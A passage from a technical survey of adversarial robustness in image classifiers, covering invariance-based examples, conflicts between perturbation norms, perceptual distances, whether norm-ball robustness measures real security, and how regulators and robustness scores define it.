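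1. Take the training images that have a different label, and rotate, shift, shear and resize them by amounts that should not change what they show.
2. Find a resulting image that is close to the original.
3. Copy part of the difference into the original. For L∞, move each pixel towards the other image by at most ε. For L0, group the strongly differing pixels into clusters, try combinations of clusters, and use an image-generating network to pick one that looks like a digit of the new class.

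The successful L0 examples changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. One member of the team also altered 50 test images by hand in a pixel editor that enforced the budget.

Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. Tramèr and colleagues counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the labellers gave the digit the same new label.

| Alteration | Images whose label changed |
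|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| L0, automatic | 55% |
| L∞, ε = 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| L∞, ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞, ε = 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| L∞, ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Defended models did worse than undefended ones on the images that people had relabelled. At ε = 0.3, an undefended network matched the human label on 33% of them, and a network adversarially trained for that budget matched it on none. At ε = 0.4, the undefended network matched it on 51%, and Binary-ABS, a defence with a robust accuracy of 60% at that budget by the usual measure, matched it on 8%. These percentages come from a few dozen images at most, so the exact values matter less than the fact that the defended model did worse at both budgets.

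The same thing happened to a model with a mathematical guarantee. Zhang and colleagues had published an MNIST network with a proof that, for 87% of test images, it gives the original label everywhere in the ball at ε = 0.4. This percentage is its certified accuracy. On the 100 automatic examples at that budget, the network gave the original label for 96%, but its label matched people's for only 63%. On the 50 handmade examples, its label matched people's for 12%.

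We would expect these two figures from a model that never changes its answer, because people relabelled 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the handmade ones, so the original label was still right for 63% and 12%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the model's answer stays the same even where a change of size ε = 0.4 alters the correct one. The handmade set is small and one person made it, but a more skilful editor could only have changed the meaning of more images. At ε = 0.3 the same editor changed the meaning of only about a quarter of the images, so the case against that budget is weaker.

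Training with larger budgets made networks more vulnerable to invariance-based examples, and even those trained to resist L∞ changes of only 0.1 were more vulnerable than undefended ones. Tramèr and colleagues explain that such networks still score well on the test set because MNIST digits are centred, upright and nearly black and white, so the data contain misleading clues that are hard to disturb. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST and survives L∞ changes of 0.4, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data made such clues less useful and improved the networks' agreement with people, but networks trained with large budgets still agreed less often than the undefended one.

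Training on invariance-based examples also helps only partly. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) compared three MNIST networks. The middle column below gives accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.3, and the last column gives agreement with people on the examples Tramèr and colleagues made by hand.

| Training | Under PGD | Invariance-based examples |
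|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Against PGD | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| On both kinds of example at once | 79.0% | 71.0% |

The combined training is a compromise between the other two, and it also needed labels from people. When Rauter and colleagues retrained the ordinary network on invariance-based examples, accuracy on clean digits dropped to 7.9% with labels assigned by the automatic method, compared with 95.0% with labels from people. They concluded that the method does not determine the labels correctly.

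### Why a perfect distance would solve the task

For an image x, let ε\*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives it a different true label. If the budget is below ε\*(x), the model may still fail on larger changes that leave the true label the same. If the budget is above ε\*(x), a model that is robust by the usual definition must keep its prediction under some change that alters the true label. Avoiding both problems would require a distance under which every input with the same true label as x is closer to x than any input with a different one.

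Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. Someone with such a distance for handwritten digits could keep one correctly labelled image of each digit and give any new image the label of the nearest one. This classifier would never make a mistake, because the image with the matching label is always nearest. Conversely, someone with a perfect classifier could define the distance between two images as 0 if they have the same label and 1 if they do not.

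This rules out a distance that gets every case right, but a useful one may still exist. With a small enough budget, a norm ball can contain only harmless changes, although it leaves out most of them. A model that fails inside such a ball has made a real mistake, but one that passes may fail when the image is shifted by one pixel.

### The conflict between norms

One response is to test a model against several norm balls at once. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, showed that robustness under one norm can conflict with robustness under another. Their main example pairs L∞ with L1, the sum of the sizes of all the changes. On CIFAR-10, they use an L∞ budget of 4/255, which lets the attacker move all 3,072 numbers in an image by 1.6% of the range. Their L1 budget of 7.8 is enough to move about eight numbers across the whole range if the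 rest stay unchanged.

Their proof uses the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, again with one strong feature, 10,000 weak ones and η = 0.03. An L∞ budget of 0.06 is enough to reverse the weak features but not to flip the strong one. With an L1 budget of 2, the attacker can flip the strong feature from −1 to +1, but reversing all the weak ones would require an L1 budget of 0.06 × 10,000 = 600.

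After the L∞ attack, an input with label +1 has a strong feature that is +1 with probability p and weak features with mean −η. An input with label −1 has the same distribution after the L1 attack, so any classifier's error rates on the two must add up to 1. The same holds with the labels exchanged. The average error under the two attacks is therefore at least 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer. Tramèr and Boneh proved a nearly identical limit for L∞ changes combined with rotations and shifts. They point out that real data are much more complicated than this problem, so the theorem does not show that the conflict is unavoidable for images.

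Their experiments do show a conflict, though its severity varies. The table gives the percentage accuracy of their MNIST networks, with budgets of 0.3 for L∞, 10 for L1 and 2 for L2. The last column is union accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every attack.

| Trained against | No attack | L∞ | L1 | L2 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 99.1 | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
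| L1 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 98.5 | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 0.4 |
| The worst of the three for each image | 97.2 | 71.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 52.4 |

If robustness to one of the three attacks did not conflict with robustness to the others, one network could match the best specialist on each attack, and its union accuracy could be as high as 71.8%. The network trained against all three reached 52.4%.

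Part of that gap comes from gradient masking, in which gradient-based attacks fail although adversarial examples still exist. Most MNIST pixels are black, and the networks learned to ignore any pixel value below about 0.3. Unlike an L∞ attacker, an L1 or L2 attacker can push a black pixel past this threshold, but the gradient below it is zero and does not show that a large change would work. The L1 and L2 attacks used in training therefore missed many damaging changes, and the networks never learned to resist them. Attacks that use no gradients later found these changes.

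On CIFAR-10 the conflict between L∞ and L1 was much milder. A network trained against both had a union accuracy of 61.1%; without any conflict it would have been 66.2%. Even a network trained against L1 alone reached 53.1%.

A network that resists each kind of change separately can also be vulnerable to an attacker who combines them. Tramèr and Boneh combined a smaller rotation and shift with smaller L∞ changes, splitting one budget between them. For networks trained against both kinds of attack, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10.

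Researchers are still studying how to train against several norms. *S2O* (2026), which adds statistics of the network's weights to adversarial training, reports the best union accuracy so far on CIFAR-10 against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks. It gives results for two sets of budgets, one with an L∞ budget of 2/255 and the other with 8/255. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) finds on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that robust accuracy falls when the attacker may use several norms.

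### Learned distances

One can also try to measure how different two images look to people, instead of combining norms. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) uses a distance called LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which is the L2 distance between the rescaled outputs of a neural network's internal layers for the two images. A change is allowed if the LPIPS distance between the original and changed images is within a fixed limit.

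In a study with online workers, the average LPIPS distance of an attack correlated closely (r = 0.94) with how often people noticed its changes. Training against LPIPS attacks also gave broader robustness than training against L2 or L∞ attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues tested networks on 100 ImageNet classes against five kinds of attack: L∞, L2, small warps, colour changes and changes to the image's JPEG compression. The best LPIPS-trained network withstood all five on 32.5% of images without having trained on any of them, compared with 12.3% after L2 training and 0.5% after L∞ training. Its accuracy on clean images was 72.6%, compared with 81.7% for the L∞-trained network. It had little robustness to attacks within the LPIPS ball, the strongest of which reduced its accuracy to 2.4%.

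The main objection is that the set of changes that count now depends on a neural network, the kind of model the test is meant to examine. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, took 12,227 cases in which people had unanimously judged one of two distorted images to be closer to a reference image. They made tiny changes to the closer image until the distance ranked it as farther away. Every distance they tested was vulnerable, including LPIPS. *R-LPIPS* (2023) shows that an L∞ change of at most 0.05 can produce a large LPIPS distance. Such a change falls outside the LPIPS ball although people can hardly see it, so a defence can fail on it without lowering its score.

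The objection is even stronger when the network under test also supplies the distance, an option Laidlaw and colleagues tried in training. If that network ignores some meaningful difference, two images that differ only in this respect have a distance of zero. The definition then requires the network to treat them alike, so its invariance-based mistakes never count as mistakes.

Several groups have tried to make the distance itself robust. *R-LPIPS* uses adversarial training. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) builds a distance with provable guarantees, and *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) starts from CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions. After adversarial training, CLIP agreed better with people about which of two images is closer to a third, and it was harder to fool. This is good evidence that learned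 distances can improve. But *LipSim*'s guarantee holds within an L2 ball, and the CLIP networks were trained against L∞ attacks, so both still use norm balls to define the changes that the distance should withstand.

### Spatial changes, human judges and held-out attacks

Rotations and shifts are easy to define exactly, and they include many of the harmless changes that norm balls leave out. Searching them by brute force takes little compute, which is useful because Engstrom and colleagues found that gradient-based attacks often got stuck at poor solutions. But adding them to the test covers only one more family of changes, so a model that passes can still fail when an image is warped or its colours change.

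*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed dropping the list of allowed changes. In its contest, the attacker may submit any image, and the model must answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. An attack succeeds if the model confidently labels the image as one of the two when every human judge agrees that it clearly shows the other. To stop models from always abstaining, the rules require correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images. A defence wins the main prize if nobody breaks it for 90 days.

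This comes closest to what people mean by a mistake, because people decide the label of each altered image. It avoids both failures of norm balls, but people have to judge every attack, and the task must be one where they agree on the labels. The outcome is also a poor basis for comparing defences. One successful image is enough to break a model, whether it has one weakness or millions, and surviving for 90 days depends partly on how hard people tried to break it.

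A less demanding alternative is to keep some kinds of attack out of training and use them only for testing. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a set of such attacks for ImageNet, four of them new, and found that the defences of the time gave little protection. This approach becomes less reliable once the attacks are published, because researchers can then choose methods that happen to do well on them, even without training on them. The score also depends on which attacks the designers included and how strong they made them.

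Recent papers have extended the lists of changes. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) trains networks against L∞ attacks and tests them on 23 kinds of change, all of them synthetic, across six datasets. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports results for 12 attacks, including warps, artificial snow and kaleidoscope patterns. A network trained against L∞ had an average accuracy of 61.7% across the 12 attacks, but withstood all of them on only 13.2% of images. For a network trained against L2, the figures were 46.0% and 0.5%. Adding a regularisation term to the L∞ training raised the 13.2% to 16.0% at best.

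Average accuracy is the relevant measure when the type of attack is independent of the image. If an attacker can try all 12 attacks on each image, union accuracy is what matters, and by that measure robustness to many kinds of change was still very low in 2025.

### Choosing the budget

Whichever distance measure researchers use, they have to decide how large a change to allow. One standard allows only changes that people can't see, and another allows any change that wouldn't alter the label people give the image. The second usually permits much larger changes, since a person can notice that a photograph has become darker and still recognise the dog in it.

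Laidlaw and colleagues used the first standard. They showed people an original and an altered image for one second each, with a short blank between them, and asked whether the two were the same. They used about 14,000 answers to choose budgets at which different kinds of attack were about equally noticeable. This makes comparisons between attack types fairer, because an L2 budget of 1 and a rotation of 10 degrees have no common unit.

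By the second standard, an L∞ budget of 0.4 on MNIST is clearly too large, and 0.3 is doubtful. Budgets for colour photographs can be too large as well. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which L∞ changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10, and other work that used changes of 32/255 to turn images of one class into another. Some defences had nevertheless aimed for robustness at 32/255. On ImageNet, where "shower curtain" is one of the 1,000 classes, a change of 16/255 can make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain.

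The standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 allows some changes that alter what an image shows. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examines a network with a robust accuracy of 73.71%, the highest at the time. AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks, fooled it on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 tried to label the altered images. By the study's criteria, 727 of them no longer clearly showed the original class. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer.

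If people would have labelled all the other images correctly, their average accuracy would be about 90%. A model that scored well above this would be giving labels that people cannot see in the pictures. The figure is rough because the labellers were few and belonged to the team, but the study also forecast separately that unlimited computing power and perfect training data could achieve close to 90%. The best network was therefore about 17 percentage points less accurate than people, although its score was 26 points below 100%.

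The study recommends removing the 727 images from the test, which raises the network's score to 79.49%. But AutoAttack produces different altered images for each model, so another network might need a different set removed and new human labelling. A smaller budget would need less checking, but it would exclude even more of the harmless changes that a model should withstand.

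## Whether small-change robustness measures security

Papers on defences often begin with a security warning that someone could alter an image too slightly for anyone to notice and cause a self-driving car or a face-recognition system to make a dangerous mistake. In 2018 Gilmer and four colleagues argued that this reasoning was weak. One of them was Goodfellow, whose one-step attack had helped to start the research on small changes. They doubted that real attackers need to keep their changes unnoticeable, so their objection would remain even if someone found a perfect formula for what people can see.

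### The argument

Gilmer and colleagues treat research on adversarial robustness as a game between an attacker and a defender. Few papers state the rules, so the group inferred them from the evaluations in more than fifty papers. Under these "standard rules", the defender first fixes a model. The attacker then receives a random input from the data, may change it within a norm ball, and wins if the model gets the changed input wrong.

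The case against using these rules to measure security runs as follows.

1. To claim that a defence improves security is to claim that it stops some attacker. The claim therefore needs a threat model and at least one real system that such an attacker might plausibly target.
2. Attackers of real systems rarely have to follow the standard rules. Many choose their own input, and those who cannot are usually free to change it visibly.
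3. An attacker with options outside the norm ball can use them against a model that resists every change inside it.

A good score under the standard rules therefore does not show that a system is secure. Most people in computer security would agree that a security claim needs a realistic attacker, and L∞-trained networks that fail on rotated images show that a model can resist one set of changes but not another. The argument depends mostly on the claim about how real attackers behave, which needs evidence.

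The criticism does not apply to older work on spam and malware, which started from real attackers, or to papers that study small changes in order to understand neural networks.

### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they may submit to the model.

| Attacker | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so that nobody can detect the change | None found |
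| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | Illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a person | Getting past a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain content or does a certain job | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

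In the streaming case, a website automatically compares each stream with the copyrighted broadcast and shuts down the ones that match. The pirate has to show this particular fight, but the viewers want the stream to stay up and will put up with a cropped picture or a large border. Pirates already use such tricks, including filming a television screen.

In the face-recognition case, the attackers are several people on a list of those banned from an area, and they succeed if any one of them gets in. The guards only check that visitors' faces are visible and that nobody behaves oddly, so the attackers can use any disguise that looks like a real face. Requiring a disguise to stay close to an original image makes sense only if somebody can compare the two, and these guards have never seen the attackers undisguised.

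A spammer composes the message from scratch, sometimes as a picture designed to get past the filter. Malware writers have similar freedom, since they can use any program that runs and causes the intended damage. No one is watching a phone thief, who can therefore hold anything in front of the camera. By 2018 people had fooled the face recognition on the iPhone X.

The group looked for a real product, service or system where it seemed realistic that an attacker could make only indistinguishable changes, and found no compelling example. Attackers may well prefer a subtle change, because it is easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone notices. But an attacker who cannot succeed subtly can make a bigger change or start from a different input, whereas the standard rules assume that the attacker gives up.

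One group's failure to find an example in 2018 is limited evidence, and the group calls its scenarios sketches, but later records of real attacks support those scenarios. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes several such attacks. ID.me, a company that checks identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes, or held up pictures and videos of someone else. According to prosecutors, a man in New Jersey used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same company's checks, as part of a $2.5 million benefit fraud.

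Another case concerns a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Researchers examined 4,600 samples on which the detector was uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

These cases are biased towards crude attacks. ID.me could count only the attempts it noticed, and a change subtle enough to make the phishing detector confident would not have been among the uncertain samples. So although the records show that crude attacks are common and sometimes work, we can't conclude from them that subtle attacks are rare.

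### The stop sign

The most popular example in papers on defences is a stop sign with tiny alterations that prevent self-driving cars from recognising it. But an attacker who wants cars to crash at a particular junction doesn't have to keep the alterations tiny. The attacker could add stickers, scratches or graffiti to the sign, or change the area around it.

A stop sign with subtle adversarial changes takes expertise to make and may not fool the car's model. The changes have to keep working as the light, distance and viewing angle vary. Knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. An attacker who wants the car to detect a different sign can cover the stop sign with a picture of the other sign.

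The car's designers have to prepare for such situations anyway. Signs blow over in the wind, some junctions are missing signs, and pedestrians wear T-shirts printed with road signs. No detector recognises every ordinary stop sign either, so the car needs a control system that keeps it safe when detection fails. Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubt that anyone should want a classifier that resists tiny changes but misses more unaltered signs.

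Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety can make an attack stronger. Somebody will soon pick up a fallen sign, while a subtly altered one might stay in place for months. But a lasting attack need not be a small one. In the best-known demonstration, researchers put plainly visible black and white stickers on real signs.

Other popular examples have similar problems. Someone who alters a number plate to fool a traffic camera could more easily spray it with a product that overexposes the photograph, which also works when people review the pictures. Someone else might alter a cheque so that a cash machine reads a larger amount. The bank will reverse that payment sooner if its staff see that the picture does not match the amount, so ordinary forgery may be the better choice.

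### The test set attack

Gilmer and colleagues propose the test set attack as a simple check on any set of rules. The attacker submits ordinary, unmodified inputs until the model makes a mistake. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable because each made some errors on its test set. They cite eleven papers whose defences increased the error rate on ordinary inputs, which makes the attack easier.

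The CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues show how much easier it is for an attacker to submit random images until one is misclassified. The chance of at least one error in n attempts is 1 − Aⁿ, where A is the accuracy on clean images.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on clean images | 4.8% | 12.7% |
| Average number of images until the first error | 21 | 8 |
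| Chance of an error within ten images | 39% | 74% |

People without training in machine learning already attack models this way. "Not Hotdog" was a phone app that decided whether a picture showed a hot dog. Gilmer and colleagues searched Twitter for its failures and found that users had fooled it with everyday objects, such as a granola bar and a traffic cone, and with a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

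The test set attack suits someone who only needs the model to make an error on some input. It is much less useful to the pirate, who has one boxing match to stream and gains nothing if the website fails to recognise a different one. Against that attacker, a small loss of ordinary accuracy could be worth accepting for a model that is harder to fool on the chosen input, provided that the robustness covers cropping and the pirate's other tricks.

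### Goodfellow's dissent

According to the paper's main text, a classifier that is wrong over a larger volume of possible inputs should be easier to attack. Goodfellow disagrees in a separate subsection. He argues that the volume of errors is usually irrelevant, and that security depends on whether an attacker can find errors easily, repeat them reliably and reuse them against other models.

Goodfellow's own one-step attack shows the difference. It produces one altered image for each original image and perturbation budget, so its outputs have zero volume in the input space. Most undefended models nevertheless misclassify most of these images, and an attacker can compute them directly, although a random search would almost never find one.

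Goodfellow also rejects the ordinary test set as the standard for judging a defence. A test that contains no attackers is too optimistic for most systems, and a test in which every input comes from an attacker is too pessimistic. Developers should estimate the real mixture. If a share q of inputs comes from attackers, a model with accuracy A on clean inputs and R on attacked ones has an overall accuracy of

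(1 − q)·A + q·R.

A defence that lowers A and raises R is worth using once q exceeds

(loss in A) / (loss in A + gain in R).

For the CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues, the defence lowers accuracy on unaltered images (A) by 7.9 points. If the ordinary network got every attacked image wrong, the defence would raise accuracy on attacked images (R) by 45.8 points. It would then improve overall accuracy once attackers supplied more than 7.9/(7.9 + 45.8), or about 15%, of the inputs.

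In Goodfellow's example, taken from earlier work with Kannan and Kurakin, the corresponding figure for a defence called adversarial logit pairing is 7.1%. Another defended model was more accurate than the logit-pairing model on clean images and more robust than the undefended model, but it was never the best choice because at every value of q one of the other two had a higher overall accuracy.

This is a better way to choose between models than clean or robust accuracy alone. It does not answer the main objection, however, because R in this example is still the accuracy against an attacker who stays inside a norm ball. The formula works equally well for other attackers, including one who uses the test set attack, but someone has to measure R for the attacker the system will actually face.

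### A toy problem

One reply is that norm balls were never supposed to describe real attackers. Gilmer and colleagues report that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended them as a toy problem that was easy to measure, and hoped its solution would carry over to harder ones. Goodfellow co-wrote both papers, so this account of the intention is reliable.

Small-change robustness is easy to measure because every image in the ball around an original is given the original's label, so a program can test a model on any number of new images without a person labelling them. Inputs outside the ball can't be labelled this way.

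By 2018, solutions had not carried over as hoped. The best defences trained models directly on the quantity that the test measures, and they gave little protection against other kinds of attack. The leading MNIST defence, for instance, failed on every image when Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background around the digits. Measuring robust accuracy also proved much harder than expected.

Gilmer and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers either drop the security claim or start from an attack that people really use. Those who drop the claim can present work on small changes as basic research on machine learning, which Goodfellow thinks may still benefit security later. For the second option, the group's example to follow is an earlier spam filter by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, designed for senders who deliberately misspell the words that filters look for. The filter still made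 mistakes, but it dealt with a common attack of its time.

### Is it at least necessary?

A stronger reply is that norm-ball robustness is necessary for security, though not sufficient. If a model fails against an attacker limited to tiny changes, it must also fail against one with no limits. Gilmer and colleagues accept the general principle behind this argument, that a more powerful attacker can always imitate a weaker one.

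Norm-ball robustness is necessary for security only if the attacker can submit every input in the ball and wants the mistakes inside it. Whether these conditions hold depends on the attacker.

Small-change robustness measures security best when the attacker is someone pirating a video of a fight, because the pirate controls every pixel of the file. A change too small to see leaves the fight just as watchable, so a matching system that fails on such changes is not secure against pirates. Small-change robustness also measures security against an attacker who can make only indistinguishable changes. In both cases, the limit on the size of a change must be small enough that no allowed change alters the correct answer.

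A spammer who sends pictures also controls the file exactly, but only wants the filter to let spam through. Robust accuracy also counts cases where a small change gets a harmless message blocked. A filter could therefore score poorly and still stop nearly all altered spam.

The argument can fail altogether for malware. A detector often works on a list of features computed from the program, and a small change to that list may not correspond to any program that runs. If the detector fails only on such impossible lists, an attacker cannot exploit those failures. Vassilev and colleagues describe the same problem in network security, where attack methods designed for images produced examples that could not occur in practice.

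The people in disguise and the phone thief reach the model through a camera, so they cannot set individual pixels. The norm ball around a camera image contains many faint patterns that no mask or make-up would produce, and a model could fail on those and still resist every disguise. Some designed patterns do still work when seen through a camera. Vassilev and colleagues mention printed spectacle frames that fooled face recognition, but these change a small part of the picture by a large amount, so an L∞ ball with a small budget excludes them. The thief also needs the phone to accept a stranger as its owner, so small changes that make it reject the owner do not help.

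Finally, security depends on the whole system, and other safeguards can make up for a fragile model. Gilmer and colleagues mention a voice assistant that notifies its owner whenever it receives a command, which would expose a hidden command. A social network can ban an account after its first forbidden upload, which leaves the attacker few chances to experiment.

Security against attackers who submit files directly therefore requires norm-ball robustness if the perturbation budget is small, the model's mistakes are useful to them and nothing else stops them. For other attackers, a failure inside the ball is a reason to run a more realistic test.

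Even where robustness is necessary, a higher score may make little practical difference. Even the large CIFAR-10 network from the RobustBench leaderboard misclassifies about a third of the test images when an attacker can make small changes to them, so an attacker given a random image fails about two times in three. But an attacker who can choose the image, as spammers can, needs only one that works, and many would still work if the score rose by five points.

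### Official definitions

Vassilev and colleagues wrote NIST report AI 100-2 to give engineers and standards bodies a common vocabulary. Its glossary defines an adversarial example as a "modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior" after deployment. The definition doesn't limit the size of the change, but elsewhere the report describes adversarial examples as similar to the original sample and says attackers often need only a minimal change. The word "modified" also implies an original, which a spam picture composed from scratch doesn't have.

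The report classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This classification does not separate attackers who must stay close to a given input from those who may submit anything, the distinction that matters most to Gilmer and colleagues.

The report is voluntary guidance and sets no test or threshold. It does not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application. Vassilev and colleagues also say that the field lacks reliable benchmarks, so results from different papers often cannot be compared. They recommend that researchers try to break their own defences with new attacks and compare defences on accuracy and robustness together.

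The European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, requires "high-risk" systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The article covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity and describes them as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". This is almost word for word the broad definition that Gilmer and colleagues use. Neither definition refers to an original input or limits the size of a change to it.

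In the article, robustness means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Most of what researchers call adversarial robustness therefore counts as cybersecurity under the Act. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), by Nolte and colleagues, similarly distinguishes adversarial robustness from "natural" robustness, which often concerns unintended shifts in the data. Nolte and colleagues also find shortcomings in the Act's provisions and try to connect its terms with those used in machine-learning research.

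The choice of heading may have practical effects. The paragraph requiring the Commission to encourage benchmarks lists accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", without naming cybersecurity. The article requires providers to state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but not its robustness against attacks. It requires measures against adversarial examples only "where appropriate", and specifies no attack, budget or minimum score.

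The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review), postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

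Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. A system that conforms to a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has requested and listed in its Official Journal, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The Commission requested such standards in May 2023 from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, which missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. An international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029, is already out (Portail Qualité, *AI ACT and Standardization*, 2026), but it is not a harmonised standard under the Act.

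The standard that will matter most for adversarial examples is still a draft, prEN 18282. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the version sent out for comment in May, has sections on adversarial testing, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge and acceptance criteria. According to the German standards body's entry for the project, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the standard will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a safeguard is adequate. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists 12 January 2027 as the publication date. The text may change before then, and following it will not create a presumption of compliance until the EU lists the finished standard in the Official Journal.

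## What a robustness score measures

A classifier is locally robust at an input x, for a budget ε, if it gives the same answer to every input within distance ε of x. It is globally robust if it is locally robust at every possible input. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) found no consensus on what counts as robustness to attack, and papers still report several different quantities under that name. Most of these summarise local robustness over a set of test images.

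### Why no useful classifier is globally robust

*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that a classifier with continuous inputs cannot be globally robust for any budget above zero, unless it gives every input the same label. If you move in a straight line from an input the classifier labels "cat" to one it labels "dog", the label has to change somewhere on the way, and at that point an arbitrarily small step can change the answer.

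The simplest example has one input number and five training points. The points 0, 0.3 and 0.4 belong to class 0, while 0.7 and 1 belong to class 1. A standard linear classifier gets all five right and switches from class 0 to class 1 at about 0.6946. The nearest training point, 0.7, is 0.0054 away, so the classifier is robust at every training point for any smaller budget, even though it is not robust at the switching point for any budget.

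Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that testing a sample of inputs cannot establish robustness. Their main example is VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for programs that verify neural networks, which draws its test inputs at random from existing datasets. They hold that any verdict of "robust" reached this way must be wrong, and that claims to certify a classifier's robustness fail for the same reason.

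The theorem is correct, but it applies equally to a classifier that never makes a mistake, because the true classes have boundaries too. It rules out robustness at every input, but a network can still be proved robust at a particular input. The example classifier's answer, for instance, is constant around 0.7 for a budget of 0.005. The tools in VNN-COMP decide this kind of local robustness. The theorem is also compatible with claims about a share of inputs. If a model has a robust accuracy of 60% on a large random sample of photographs, it will have about the same robust accuracy on other photographs from the same source, even though it is not robust at inputs next to its boundary.

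Izza and Marques-Silva anticipate this reply and answer that a distribution inferred from a few examples may be wrong, and that improbable inputs are still possible. Their answer is a good reason not to extend a score to inputs unlike the test set, particularly if an attacker can choose the starting image, but it does not make the score wrong for the inputs it describes.

Their experiments used a verification program to search for two inputs within ε of each other that received different labels. Even at ε = 0.001, the program found such pairs for three networks in less than a minute each, but it ran out of time on two others. Every non-constant classifier has such pairs, so the experiments also fail to show that any lie near realistic images.

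Other definitions avoid the problem. Some let the classifier abstain near its boundary, so that no two neighbouring inputs receive different labels. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) requires robustness only where the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold, and looks for the lowest threshold at which this requirement is met. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) measures the probability that a randomly drawn input fails a test of local robustness, which is close to what benchmarks already estimate. None of these definitions has become standard, and *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) concludes that a precise definition of global robustness still needs work.

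### Upper and lower estimates

Computing robust accuracy exactly requires deciding whether the model is locally robust at every test image it classifies correctly. This is rarely feasible, so papers report one of two estimates. Accuracy under attack is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which a particular attack finds no adversarial example. This estimate is too high if any of those images has an adversarial example that the attack missed. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which there is a proof of local robustness. It underestimates robust accuracy when the proof method fails on an image where the model is robust.

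Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher tests a model on 1,000 images at one budget.

| Result | Images |
|---|---|
| Misclassified without any attack | 150 |
| Classified correctly, but broken by the attack | 250 |
| Classified correctly and certified | 420 |
| Classified correctly, neither broken nor certified | 180 |

Of the 1,000 test images, 850 are classified correctly and 600 of those survive the attack, so accuracy under attack is 60%. Certified accuracy is 42%. The true robust accuracy on these images lies between the two, depending on how many of the 180 images that survive the attack but lack a proof are in fact robust. Adding more test images would not close the gap. If a stronger attack broke 60 of the 180, the upper limit would fall to 54%, and if a stronger proof method certified 50 of them, the lower limit would rise to 47%.

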